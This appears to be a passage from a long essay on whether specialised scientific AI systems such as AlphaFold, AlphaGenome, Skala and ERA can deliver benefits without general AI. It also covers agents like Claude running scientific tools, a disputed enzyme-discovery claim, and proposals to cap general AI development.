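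Others went to Gemini projects, which suggests a change of priorities. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said that for nine years its strategy had been to give each project a grand challenge with a concrete goal, and that this strategy "has evolved". The Decoder reports that the company is now also building Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. Earlier in 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, and his colleague Jonas Adler had joined a team trying to improve Google's AI for writing code. After finishing AlphaFold they could presumably have worked on anything, so their move suggests that coding was Google's most pressing need.

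Money may also have mattered. AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and Scientific American mentions reports that Hassabis's decision to give it away caused friction inside the company.

In June 2026 Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, the company behind Claude (The Next Web, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Adler and another AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, also left for Anthropic. DeepMind employees who spoke anonymously to Nolan attributed the recent departures to generous offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of owning shares before those rivals went public (Nolan 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google replied that people move between technology companies all the time. None of these reasons has much to do with proteins,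 but the departures are good evidence that general AI companies now compete for the people who build narrow systems, which may make such teams harder to keep together. The three may still work on biology, since Anthropic launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, earlier in the year.

### Hassabis and Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026; Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and still runs Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily management, told staff that his main concern was the plan for Gemini.

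The change at DeepMind favours general models, though Hassabis himself seems to be moving away from them. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive (*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, 2026). He plans to spend more time at Isomorphic, although his message to staff was mostly about general AI, which he believes is close.

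On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion. The investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Alphabet and a British government fund also took part. This is the best evidence so far that narrow scientific AI can attract large investments without relying on a general AI laboratory's research budget.

The money still comes from investors, who will get it back only if Isomorphic Labs earns enough from its drugs or partnerships. The company reports good preclinical results, but none of its own drugs has entered human trials. AlQuraishi pointed out in 2020 that most of the cost of developing a drug comes in later stages, where predicting a protein's structure helps little. Isomorphic also describes using agents that reason about biological systems alongside its prediction models, so some of what investors have paid for may not be narrow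 AI.

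## Attempts to repeat the success in other sciences, 2022–2026

DeepMind chooses its scientific problems using a short list of criteria, which anyone can use to guess where a specialised system might work next. Since 2022, researchers in several other fields have tried to repeat the successes in protein structure and weather prediction. Neural networks have brought clear gains in gene regulation and quantum chemistry, but those that predict how cells respond to genetic changes have struggled to beat simply adding up the effects of the individual changes.

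### What a suitable problem needs

In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, Demis Hassabis gave the familiar criteria for a problem suited to AI: a vast search space, a clear objective and plenty of data. He also accepted an accurate and efficient simulator in place of the data. A simulator can produce training examples in a field with few measurements.

IFP calls such systems natural law models, meaning AI models that learn a natural phenomenon from experimental data or physics simulations. It says a project needs large, standardised data sets, people who know both the science and machine learning, and computing power. The computing can be cheap. IFP estimates that training GenCast, DeepMind's ensemble weather model, probably cost about $10,000. Data are usually the obstacle, and IFP thinks existing models have mostly taken the "low-hanging fruit". In cell biology, for example, nobody can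 yet follow many different molecules through a living cell over time.

Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, put more weight on how scientists organise their work. They argue that the protein structure contests mattered because they gave a whole field one well-defined problem and a consistent way to score it. They also blame incompatible records. In one project, matching up nine files from a cancer imaging archive took 329.5 hours. Both work for Hugging Face, which hosts shared models and data, so their remedy suits their employer.

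Even tidy data can have too few samples for the number of variables. In Channing and Ghosh's example, a typical cancer study might measure 10,000 genes in 100 patients. A formula with one adjustable weight per gene can then fit almost any outcome perfectly, including random numbers, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the genes predict the outcome.

### Gene regulation

AlphaGenome, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, predicts the effects of changes in DNA that does not code for proteins. This DNA contains more than 98% of observed human genetic variation. Much of the control over which genes a cell uses also lies there. A muscle cell and an immune cell, for example, carry almost the same DNA but use different genes. When the project began in 2019, biologists had already run thousands of experiments measuring gene activity (The New York Times, 2026). DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on data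 from public collections such as ENCODE and GTEx (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, describe a network that takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement along them for human cells. These include how active each gene is, how accessible the DNA is, and where the cell cuts and rejoins its RNA copies of genes (splicing). To estimate the effect of a mutation, the program runs the network twice and subtracts:

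$$\Delta = f(x_{\text{mutant}}) - f(x_{\text{original}}).$$

Earlier networks could cover a long stretch of DNA or give detailed results, but not both. Borzoi, the strongest general rival, reads up to about 500,000 letters but gives its results in blocks of 32, while SpliceAI gives a result for every letter but reads 10,000 or fewer. Length matters because the stretches of DNA that switch a gene on can be far from it. Of 471 experimentally confirmed links between such a stretch and a gene, 465 span less than a million letters.

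Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome on parts of the genome left out of its training and compared it with the best outside model for each task. AlphaGenome outperformed those models in 22 of 24 comparisons. It also matched or outperformed the best outside model in 25 of 26 tests on the effects of mutations. These are demanding baselines, since many of the outside models specialise in a single kind of measurement.

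AlphaGenome's advantage over other models varies a lot by task. When predictions are limited to those confident enough to get the direction of a mutation's effect right 90% of the time, AlphaGenome covers 41% of the known variants that alter gene activity, and Borzoi covers 19%. But in one category of harmful mutations that affect splicing, AlphaGenome scored only 0.66 to 0.64 for Pangolin, a specialised program, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pangolin did better on a different splicing test. AlphaGenome also had trouble predicting how gene activity differs between cell types.

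An outside test of AlphaGenome was less encouraging. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* measured whether variants linked to severe COVID-19 change the activity of short pieces of DNA in lung cells. AlphaGenome predicted some effect for 18 of the 29 variants that changed activity and for 64 of the 137 that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Its predictions of gene activity barely correlated with the measured effects. However, the sample is small, and this kind of experiment tests DNA outside its normal place in the chromosome, whereas AlphaGenome learned mostly from DNA in place.

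In September 2026 DeepMind published predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome, three at each position. DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) reports that researchers at the Broad Institute used the predictions to find a mutation that earlier work on a rare disease had overlooked. The mutation affects DNM1, a gene linked to severe epilepsy. A geneticist at the University of Exeter, using data from more than 54,000 people, found 22% more links between non-coding DNA and measured traits by grouping rare variants according to their predicted effects. Both examples come from partners DeepMind chose, but experiments confirmed that the DNM1 mutation disrupts splicing as predicted.

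The atlas covers only single-letter changes, which cannot explain every genetic disease, as Scientific American points out. Drug companies will have to pay to use it. In Qubit's *Az emberi genom AI-atlaszával rukkolt elő a Google DeepMind*, the bioinformatician Martin Kircher welcomes the atlas as a useful and generous way to share a strong model. The article adds that the atlas does not replace laboratory experiments.

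AlphaGenome 2 followed in November and addresses the weakness on cell types. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, give the network a description of the cell as well as the DNA, so it can predict different effects for the same mutation in different cells. It can infer this description from measurements of gene activity, which lets it handle cell states absent from its training data. That data included more than 107 million single-cell profiles. On data from 28 types of immune cell, the network identified 30% of the variants that cause changes in gene activity, compared with 16% for a version of AlphaGenome adapted to the task, according to *ИИ от Google DeepMind научился находить мутации, которые запускают болезни* (2026).

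These are DeepMind's own results. One showcase example, how a mutation drives inflammatory bowel disease through the gene ETS2, was a mechanism that other scientists had already published, so it shows that the model can recover a known answer. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils AlphaGenome 2 to predict the impact of genetic variants* reports that AlphaGenome 2 needs more computing power than the first version and so does not yet replace it. The model still misses 70% of the causal variants in its developers' test. Specialised AI has succeeded in gene regulation, but far less completely than in protein structure.

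### Predicting how cells respond

Attempts at a closely related problem, predicting how switching genes on or off changes the activity of a cell's other genes, have gone much worse. Biologists can measure these changes in the lab, but predicting them would save many experiments, because about 20,000 human genes can be paired in some 200 million ways. Several groups therefore trained large neural networks on measurements from millions of cells, much as developers train language models on text.

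Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested five such networks, and two other deep learning models, in a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*. They used an experiment in which biologists had switched on 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline was addition. If *Δ_A* is the measured change from switching on gene A, on a logarithmic scale, the prediction for a pair is

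$$\hat\Delta_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B.$$

If A doubles the activity of a third gene and B quadruples it, the baseline predicts that A and B together will multiply it by eight. None of the deep learning models predicted the effects of the pairs more accurately than this baseline.

Adding two genes' separate effects can't predict the most interesting cases, in which the genes together do something that neither would suggest alone. The networks could in principle have predicted these cases, but they were no better at finding them than a baseline that predicts no change. In a further test, on genes that were never switched on or off in the training data, none of the networks consistently beat a simple linear model.

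The number of cells in the training data overstates how much the networks had to learn from. A million cells with the same gene switched on give a precise measurement of that one intervention, but little information about the effect of switching on a different gene. AlphaGenome has an easier task in this respect, because every stretch of the genome is a different example of how sequence relates to activity.

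The debate has since shifted to scoring, with some researchers objecting that common scores reward a model for always predicting the average response, which would hide real progress by the networks. In 2025 the Arc Institute, which made the DNA model Evo 2, started an annual contest that uses unpublished measurements and is modelled on the protein structure contests. The institute also released State, a model trained on far more interventions, which it says beats the simple baselines. If results on new data confirm this, the 2025 failure will seem more likely to have come from a shortage of data than from a flaw in the approach.

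### Fluid equations

Scientists have known the equations of fluid dynamics since the nineteenth century, and computers can solve them very accurately given enough computing time. Many papers claim that neural networks solve them hundreds or thousands of times faster. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed these claims in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method on fluid-related equations, 60 had compared the network with a weak baseline.

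Two easy ways to get a weak baseline are to choose a slow solver when a faster one exists and to run a good solver at much higher accuracy than the network achieves. Suppose a solver for a two-dimensional flow uses a grid eight times finer in each direction than it needs to match the network's accuracy. It has 64 times as many grid cells to update and usually has to take eight times as many steps, so it does 512 times as much work. A network that is 500 times faster than this solver is no faster than the same solver on the coarser grid.

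McGreivy and Hakim therefore ask for comparisons against an efficient solver, at equal accuracy or equal running time. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish negative results, so even a careful reader of the literature would get too optimistic an impression. IFP cites McGreivy's experience when it asks developers to publicise their failures.

Weather forecasting is also a problem in fluid dynamics, and networks can beat the physics models at it because they learn from a record that observations have corrected. In most tests on fluid equations, the right answer is a solver's output, so a network can beat the solver only on speed. Specialised networks can still be useful where ordinary solvers work poorly. In September 2025, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities used them to find new unstable singularities in simplified fluid equations. These are solutions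 in which some quantity becomes infinite, but which the slightest disturbance destroys.

### Skala and quantum chemistry

Density functional theory, the method behind GNoME's stability calculations, has one part that nobody knows exactly. It writes the energy of a molecule in terms of its electron density *n*:

$$E[n] = T_s[n] + \int v(\mathbf r)\,n(\mathbf r)\,d\mathbf r + J[n] + E_{xc}[n].$$

The first three terms are the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact, the attraction between the electrons and the nuclei, and the ordinary electrical repulsion within the electron cloud. Computers can calculate all three. The last term, the exchange-correlation functional, covers everything else, and chemists have spent decades designing approximations to it by hand.

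Microsoft's Skala, introduced in June 2025, is a neural network that computes this term. Few suitable measurements exist, so Microsoft and its collaborators generated training data with quantum-mechanical methods that are much more accurate than DFT but far too slow for routine use. They trained Skala on about 150,000 energy differences. On a standard test of the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms, its average error was about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the accuracy chemists usually want for predicting experiments. That was roughly half the error of the best hand-designed functional in the comparison, and Skala also needs less computation than functionals of that class.

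The first version of Skala was only competitive with the best existing functionals on a broader test of chemistry with light elements. The accurate reference methods are practical only for small molecules, so there is less data to train Skala on metals and large solids. Microsoft has released the functional, so other chemists can test it on their own problems.

Skala replaces a single unknown term and leaves the rest of the physics unchanged. It was compared with functionals that chemists use, so it avoids the problem of weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found in fluid dynamics. It also shows that a laboratory can sometimes generate the data it lacks, provided that a slow but trustworthy calculation exists.

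### A test with three planets

Where data are scarce, designers can build knowledge into a network, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2. A small experiment on gravity tests how far more data can make up for the lack of it. The experimenter simulated three bodies attracting one another and trained five networks to predict their motion. Simulation supplies as much data as anyone wants, and Newton's law gives the exact answer:

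$$\mathbf a_i = \sum_{j\neq i} G m_j\,\frac{\mathbf r_j-\mathbf r_i}{\lVert \mathbf r_j-\mathbf r_i\rVert^3}.$$

The acceleration of each body is the sum of contributions from the other two. A graph neural network similarly sums the messages each body receives from the other two, so it only has to learn what one message should contain. The other networks were a transformer, a plain network, and two plain networks with extra physics, such as a penalty for failing to conserve energy. All had about 37,000 parameters and trained on 20 million examples from 100,000 simulated runs of ten seconds each.

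The graph network easily outperformed the other models, even the two with extra physics. Its predicted orbits drifted from the true ones but still looked like motion under gravity. In the transformer's predictions, single bodies wiggled through empty space as if orbiting something that was not there. The transformer had apparently memorised the shapes of orbits without learning that they involve a second body.

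Doubling the size of every network barely changed the short-term error. The experimenter then gave the transformer a million parameters, about 13 times as many as the enlarged graph network, and three times as much data. The transformer then had smaller errors over full 30-second runs. The graph network was still more accurate for roughly the first ten seconds, the length of the training runs, but less accurate after that.

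Neither network had learned the law of gravity. When the experimenter started them with a sun, an earth and a moon, the graph network sent the earth falling towards the sun. The transformer roughly kept the earth's orbit but moved the earth and moon out of the plane in which all three bodies were moving. Leaving the plane is stronger evidence that a network hasn't learned gravity than losing track of an orbit, because no force in this system points out of the plane. Even an excellent model will eventually lose track of an orbit, since three-body motion is often chaotic.

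The experiment shows that enormous amounts of perfect data don't guarantee that a network will find the simple law behind them. It is much weaker evidence about transformers in general. The transformer received the last eight states of the system while the graph network received only the current one, which may explain its advantage in long runs. Its attention also seems to have linked moments in time instead of bodies. A transformer that treated each body as a separate element would have had something close to the graph network's advantage from the start. The networks were also tiny. GraphCast, itself small by current standards, has about 37 times as many parameters as the largest.

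A larger experiment had a similar result. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems that predicted orbits accurately without any internal representation of gravity. Channing and Ghosh reproduce a picture of this kind of failure, in which the forces implied by an accurate orbit predictor look nothing like Newton's. This matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know what happens in conditions nobody has recorded, though it may not matter to a forecaster who stays within familiar ones.

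### Do the conditions predict the outcomes?

The table compares seven fields with Hassabis's conditions.

| Field | Vast search space | Clear objective | Data or simulator | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Yes | Yes, with blind contests | Public archive of measured structures | Very large gain |
| Weather | Not in the usual sense | Yes, checked daily | ERA5, corrected by observations | Better on most variables |
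| New crystals | Yes | Calculated stability only | DFT | Many predictions, few useful materials |
| Gene regulation | Yes | Many separate tests | Thousands of public experiments | Solid gain, much still missed |
| Cell response | Yes | Disputed | Few interventions measured | No reliable gain in the 2025 test |
| Fluid equations | Not in the usual sense | Yes | Excellent simulators | Most claimed gains doubtful |
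| Quantum chemistry | Yes | Yes | Slow but accurate calculations | Clear gain on small molecules |

Whether a problem has a vast search space does little to distinguish the successes from the failures. Weather forecasting succeeded without one, unless every possible state of the atmosphere counts, and by that standard nearly every problem has one. The data condition is more useful because it correctly identifies cell response as a hard case. But fluid dynamics has excellent simulators and a clear objective, and its results are among the weakest. GNoME had a vast search space, a quantity to minimise and a simulator, yet chemists still can't use most of the materials it found.

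Two further conditions would explain these exceptions. The objective has to measure what people want, which calculated stability does not. There also has to be room to improve on existing methods, and good fluid solvers often leave none. IFP's requirement for people who know both fields also helps explain the results in fluids, since an expert in numerical methods would be less likely to choose a weak baseline. Computing power explains little, because some of the best results needed little of it.

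All these conditions were identified in hindsight. Hassabis described his after AlphaFold had succeeded, and IFP derived its list by studying models it already considered successful, including GNoME. The two extra conditions come from the same seven fields they explain, and with so few cases almost any reasonable list could be made to fit. The conditions are a sensible guide for choosing a project, but nobody has yet shown that they can be used to forecast which sciences will repeat the success. Predicting cell response offers a fair test. If the field lacks data, networks should start to beat simple addition as biologists measure more interventions, and the contests will show whether they do.

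## General-purpose models as users, builders and rivals of specialised systems, 2024–2026

A field without enough data for its own AlphaFold may still get help from general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini. These models now run existing scientific neural networks, write new scientific software and occasionally do research for which nobody has built a specialised system. These uses differ in what they imply about whether scientific capability can be separated from general AI. An agent that runs AlphaFold still depends on it, whereas a model that could work out protein structures unaided would make it redundant.

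### Agents that run specialised models

AI companies have quickly connected their models to scientific tools. Claude Science gives Claude access to more than 60 databases and tools. Poltorak (2026), in *Anthropic’s release of Claude Science will help speed up drug discovery*, describes it as Anthropic's answer to GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Anthropic also describes Biomni, a Stanford University system that gives an agent hundreds of biomedical tools. Google packages the instructions for using a scientific tool as a "skill" that an agent can load. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Google said when it announced AlphaGenome 2 that such a skill would soon be available on Antigravity, its platform for building agents. Isomorphic Labs says it combines its prediction models with "powerful proprietary agents", but gives no measurements of what the agents add.

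Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign to design small proteins that stick to 15 different targets. Staff wrote a long prompt and gave Claude publicly available design and folding models, with the chips to run them. Claude then worked for one or two days while staff only approved access requests and kept the computers running. It chose where on each target to aim and which models to combine, ran several rounds of improvement and selected the final designs. The specialised models generated the shapes and sequences and predicted whether they would fit the target. Adaptyv Bio, one of two outside companies that made and tested the proteins, recommends the same division of labour, with a general model to plan, specialised models to design and predict, and a laboratory to measure.

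Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their target, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked. Mythos Preview, the stronger of the two Claude models in the campaign, had a hit rate of 27% when it handled all its targets in one session and 35% when it handled each separately. The separate sessions had up to 2,500 chip-hours per target, more than twice what each target could get in the joint session, so the extra computing may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10–15%.

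It is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the agent. The 10–15% comes from other people's campaigns, with different targets and budgets, and Anthropic reports no comparison with a fixed script running the same models on the same chips. People had also supplied a lot of guidance in advance, in a prompt of about 30,000 tokens. A public competition on one target, RBX1, allows a closer comparison. On that target, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, against 3.7% of the competition entries, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winner. But the entrants' skills and computers presumably varied greatly. On maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives a binder little to hold, none of Claude's 90 designs clearly worked.

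The agent's clearest contribution is speed. Anthropic says that running these models usually takes experts days or weeks. Suppose it takes three weeks and the laboratory tests take another three. An agent that does the first part in two days shortens the whole process from 42 days to 23, which is less than twice as fast. Gwern's own formula gives this limit when the slow step is an experiment.

### Language models that write scientific software

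*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), a Google system that writes programs for scientific tasks whose results a computer can score. Like AlphaEvolve, ERA uses a language model to revise programs repeatedly, but it also gives the model ideas from research papers.

ERA starts by giving the model a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule. It runs the program that comes back, records the score, picks one of the programs written so far and asks the model to improve it. The pick goes to the program *u* with the highest value of

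$$r_u + c\,\frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V_u}.$$

Here *r_u* is higher for programs that rank better, and *n* is the number of programs so far. *V_u* starts at one and rises by one whenever the search adds a descendant of *u*, and *N* is the sum of *V_u* over all programs. The constant *c*, which Aygün and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search favours programs it has explored less.

With 100 programs ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and a total count of 400, the second term is 0.2/(1 + *V_u*). If the best program has a count of 39, its value is 1.005. A program with a rank of 0.99 and a count of 1 has a value of 1.09, so ERA works on that one next. A middling program gets at most 0.6. The search therefore moves among the leading programs and can return to an older one when its current line of work stops improving.

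One test used measurements of gene activity in single cells. Biologists who combine such data from several laboratories have to remove differences caused by equipment and procedure without erasing real differences between cells. Aygün and colleagues gave ERA summaries of nine published methods for doing this, and its versions outperformed eight of the originals. The best version scored 14% higher than any published method on the leaderboard. It combined two existing methods, one that corrects overall differences between laboratories and one that matches similar cells across them. ERA found this combination on its 429th attempt. The researchers confirmed by editing the code by hand that the correction step also improved the published program.

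They then had ERA combine methods in pairs and try ideas from two other AI systems. Of 87 programs, 40 beat every method on the public leaderboard, and 29 of those 40 combined two methods. ERA had optimised its programs on a separate data set, so it had not tuned them to the leaderboard's test data. But the leaderboard covered only 15 of the nearly 300 existing methods.

The result on COVID-19 is harder to interpret. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates forecasts of hospital admissions from dozens of expert teams and combines them into one. The score for these forecasts, like the CRPS for weather, rewards both accuracy and the right amount of spread. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's average error was 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast. In a shorter test, 14 of ERA's programs beat the combined forecast. But the expert teams submitted their forecasts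 before anyone knew the outcome, while Aygün and colleagues ran ERA's forecasts afterwards with the data available in May 2025, which may have been more complete than what the teams had.

On a collection of 28 forecasting data sets from seven fields, ERA also beat every entry on the leaderboard, including large neural networks trained for forecasting. Most of its solutions relied on gradient boosting, an established technique that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. So a general-purpose model wrote narrow programs that run without it, mostly using established methods. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving a predictive model from scientific discovery, which they say requires reasoning about theories and causes.

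The benefit of a stronger language model varied by task. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap model, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did only modestly better. A revised version of the paper, which *ResearchLoop* (2026) lists as published in Nature, adds newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the error on a flu forecasting task from 93 to 73, but its advantage over Flash on the single-cell task was within the usual variation between runs. If governments had frozen general AI at its 2025 level, scientists could still have built much of this software, though some of it would have been noticeably worse.

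### Could a general model do the job alone?

To displace a specialised system, a general-purpose model has to do the same job without calling that system. IFP argues that specialised models are useful now, and that general models would need the same scientific data sets anyway, in reply to the view, based on the "bitter lesson", that general models will displace specialised ones. The point about data seems right for public funders, who could pay for data without guessing which kind of model will use it.

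Anthropic's protein campaign can't show whether a general model could predict structures unaided, since Claude had folding models to work with. A direct test would be to give a general model an amino acid sequence and no folding software, then compare its coordinates with an unpublished structure. A protein of 300 residues has roughly 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen, so the answer would be about 7,000 numbers, which a language model could write out. A crystal's energy is a single number, but the prediction would have to be very accurate, since so many candidates lie close to the hull.

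Weather is different because a global state as detailed as GraphCast's is far too large to write out as text at each six-hour step of the forecast. A general-purpose model would more plausibly compete by training its own weather network, which would make it another builder of specialised systems.

General models can already replace some conventional software. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two laboratory instruments that chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. Claude had no access to the manufacturers' programs and had to work out one undocumented file format. It returned results in about 20 minutes and measured the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. This was one routine sample, and the mathematics is in textbooks. AlphaFold 2's skill, by contrast, is in its trained parameters, so an agent would have to download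 them or train a comparable network.

### The enzyme claim

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a kind of discovery that no specialised system was built to make. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had formed a biology research group that spring and asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and selected 20 for closer study.

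In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA next to the gene for one such enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein. It spotted them "by eye", according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The company's scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments, and the early ones suggest that ART may be programmable, as CRISPR is. But nobody knows what ART does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* points out that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic therefore credits Claude with finding the repeats and the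 additional protein.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. He said that his team had been studying the same system for years (NDTV, *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*) and had been sharing its research with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished one (Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

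If Mestre's work describes the same system, he found it first, whatever Claude knew. Claude's result would then be less new, but also more credible if Claude reached it independently. Anthropic says it does not train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV says there is no established evidence that the company used his work. Outsiders would need to see the training data to check. The agents' logs could show how they reached the repeats, but probably not whether earlier exposure had made this candidate look interesting. Until someone settles this, the case is weak evidence that Claude can make a discovery on its own. It is better evidence that many agents can sort through a database quickly, which Mestre does not seem to dispute.

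A later result from Anthropic raises the problem of credit in a milder form. Vaults are barrel-shaped protein particles of unknown function, which biologists knew mainly from animals and other complex organisms. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found them in 29 large groups of bacteria. The scientists were able to purify 15 of the candidates in the laboratory, and seven of these formed vault-like particles. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search result, because earlier research had suggested it, and thought the experiments were the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, found it hard to say how much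 of the credit belongs to Claude and how much to the company's money.

Both projects began with an open-ended search, and nobody can write a program that scores how interesting a finding is. General models can therefore attempt work that systems like AlphaFold or ERA cannot, but people then have to check the results, which is slow and expensive.

### Tools inside agents and tools alone

Gwern expected economic pressure to turn tools into agents, and companies are now building agents around tools much as he predicted. But the tools themselves have mostly stayed separate, which is close to Drexler's picture of bounded services. By January 2026 more than 3,000 scientists had used AlphaGenome through its programming interface, which handled about a million requests a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). DeepMind then released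 the model itself. Researchers can look up its predictions on a free website, and AlphaGenome 2 was available for non-commercial research before its skill for agents was ready.

The same is true of the protein models in Anthropic's campaign, which are public. A laboratory that lost access to Claude could keep using them, with more work and perhaps fewer hits. It could not keep using IsoDDE, because Isomorphic keeps both its models and its agents private. That is a commercial decision and has little to do with whether the models need the agents.

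Anthropic already keeps protein design out of general access in Claude Fable 5, because the same skills could help someone develop a biological weapon. The specialised design models it could be combined with remain available to anyone who knows how to run them.

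## The proposal to keep specialised systems and restrict general ones, 2022–2026

Several writers on AI policy want governments to restrict the most capable general-purpose systems and leave specialised ones such as AlphaFold largely alone. They think that most of the danger comes from general AI and that much of the benefit is available without it. Critics object that general agents would do far more good than AlphaFold, and that specialised biological models can be dangerous too.

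### From safer substitutes to legal limits

In 2022 Sandbrink and colleagues proposed developing safer substitutes for dangerous technologies sooner, but a substitute lowers the risk only if it reduces demand for the dangerous technology. Narrow scientific AI has not reduced demand for general AI. Companies kept investing in general models after AlphaFold succeeded, and DeepMind moved some of AlphaFold's developers to Gemini. Later proposals therefore add legal limits on general AI.

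The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the fullest case for such limits in the March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). AlphaGo was very competent but narrow, a small language model is general but not very competent, and a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. Aguirre thinks systems with two of these properties are more useful and riskier than systems with one, and need careful management. He would prohibit only systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, until people know how to build them safely.

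Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing used to train and run AI. He would also make developers of systems that combine all three properties strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt, which would give companies a financial reason to keep a scientific tool narrow.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, calls the systems he would keep "Tool AI". Under his proposal, people could combine several tools into a larger system, provided that humans stay "deeply and centrally involved" and make the important decisions. Some current uses of narrow models may not meet this standard. In Anthropic's protein campaign, for example, Claude made most of the design decisions. A protein-folding model could therefore be an acceptable tool when a biologist runs it, but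 a system in which an AI agent runs the same model might not be acceptable.

Others have drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, aimed at systems that outperform human reasoning. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give much more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its earlier name. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that leads to more capable general models. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP.

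Scher and colleagues want narrow science to continue. They promise "explicit carve-outs for safe, application-specific AI activities", such as self-driving cars, and say the research ban should still allow "safe and beneficial narrow AI models". But training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. AlphaFold 2 depended on a new network design but was small enough to avoid this rule. A team with an equally original idea for a larger biological model would need permission before testing it.

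### Are general agents useful for the same reason they are dangerous?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, thinks AlphaFold will do much less for human health than agents that can replace workers in many jobs. Medical progress depends on whole industries as well as on research. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed large plants for liquefying helium, which medical researchers would not have built. Better medical AI might likewise improve one step and leave the others slow, whereas general agents could work on all of them.

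Barnett also argues that people both want and fear these agents because the agents would greatly speed up technological progress. If so, no rule can remove the danger without also removing much of the benefit.

Aguirre accepts that cures will take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". But he points out that the world already has biologists and chemists, who could do much more with better tools. He says that if AGI offers benefits that tools can't, people can wait until someone knows how to build it safely, and almost everyone would still receive those benefits.

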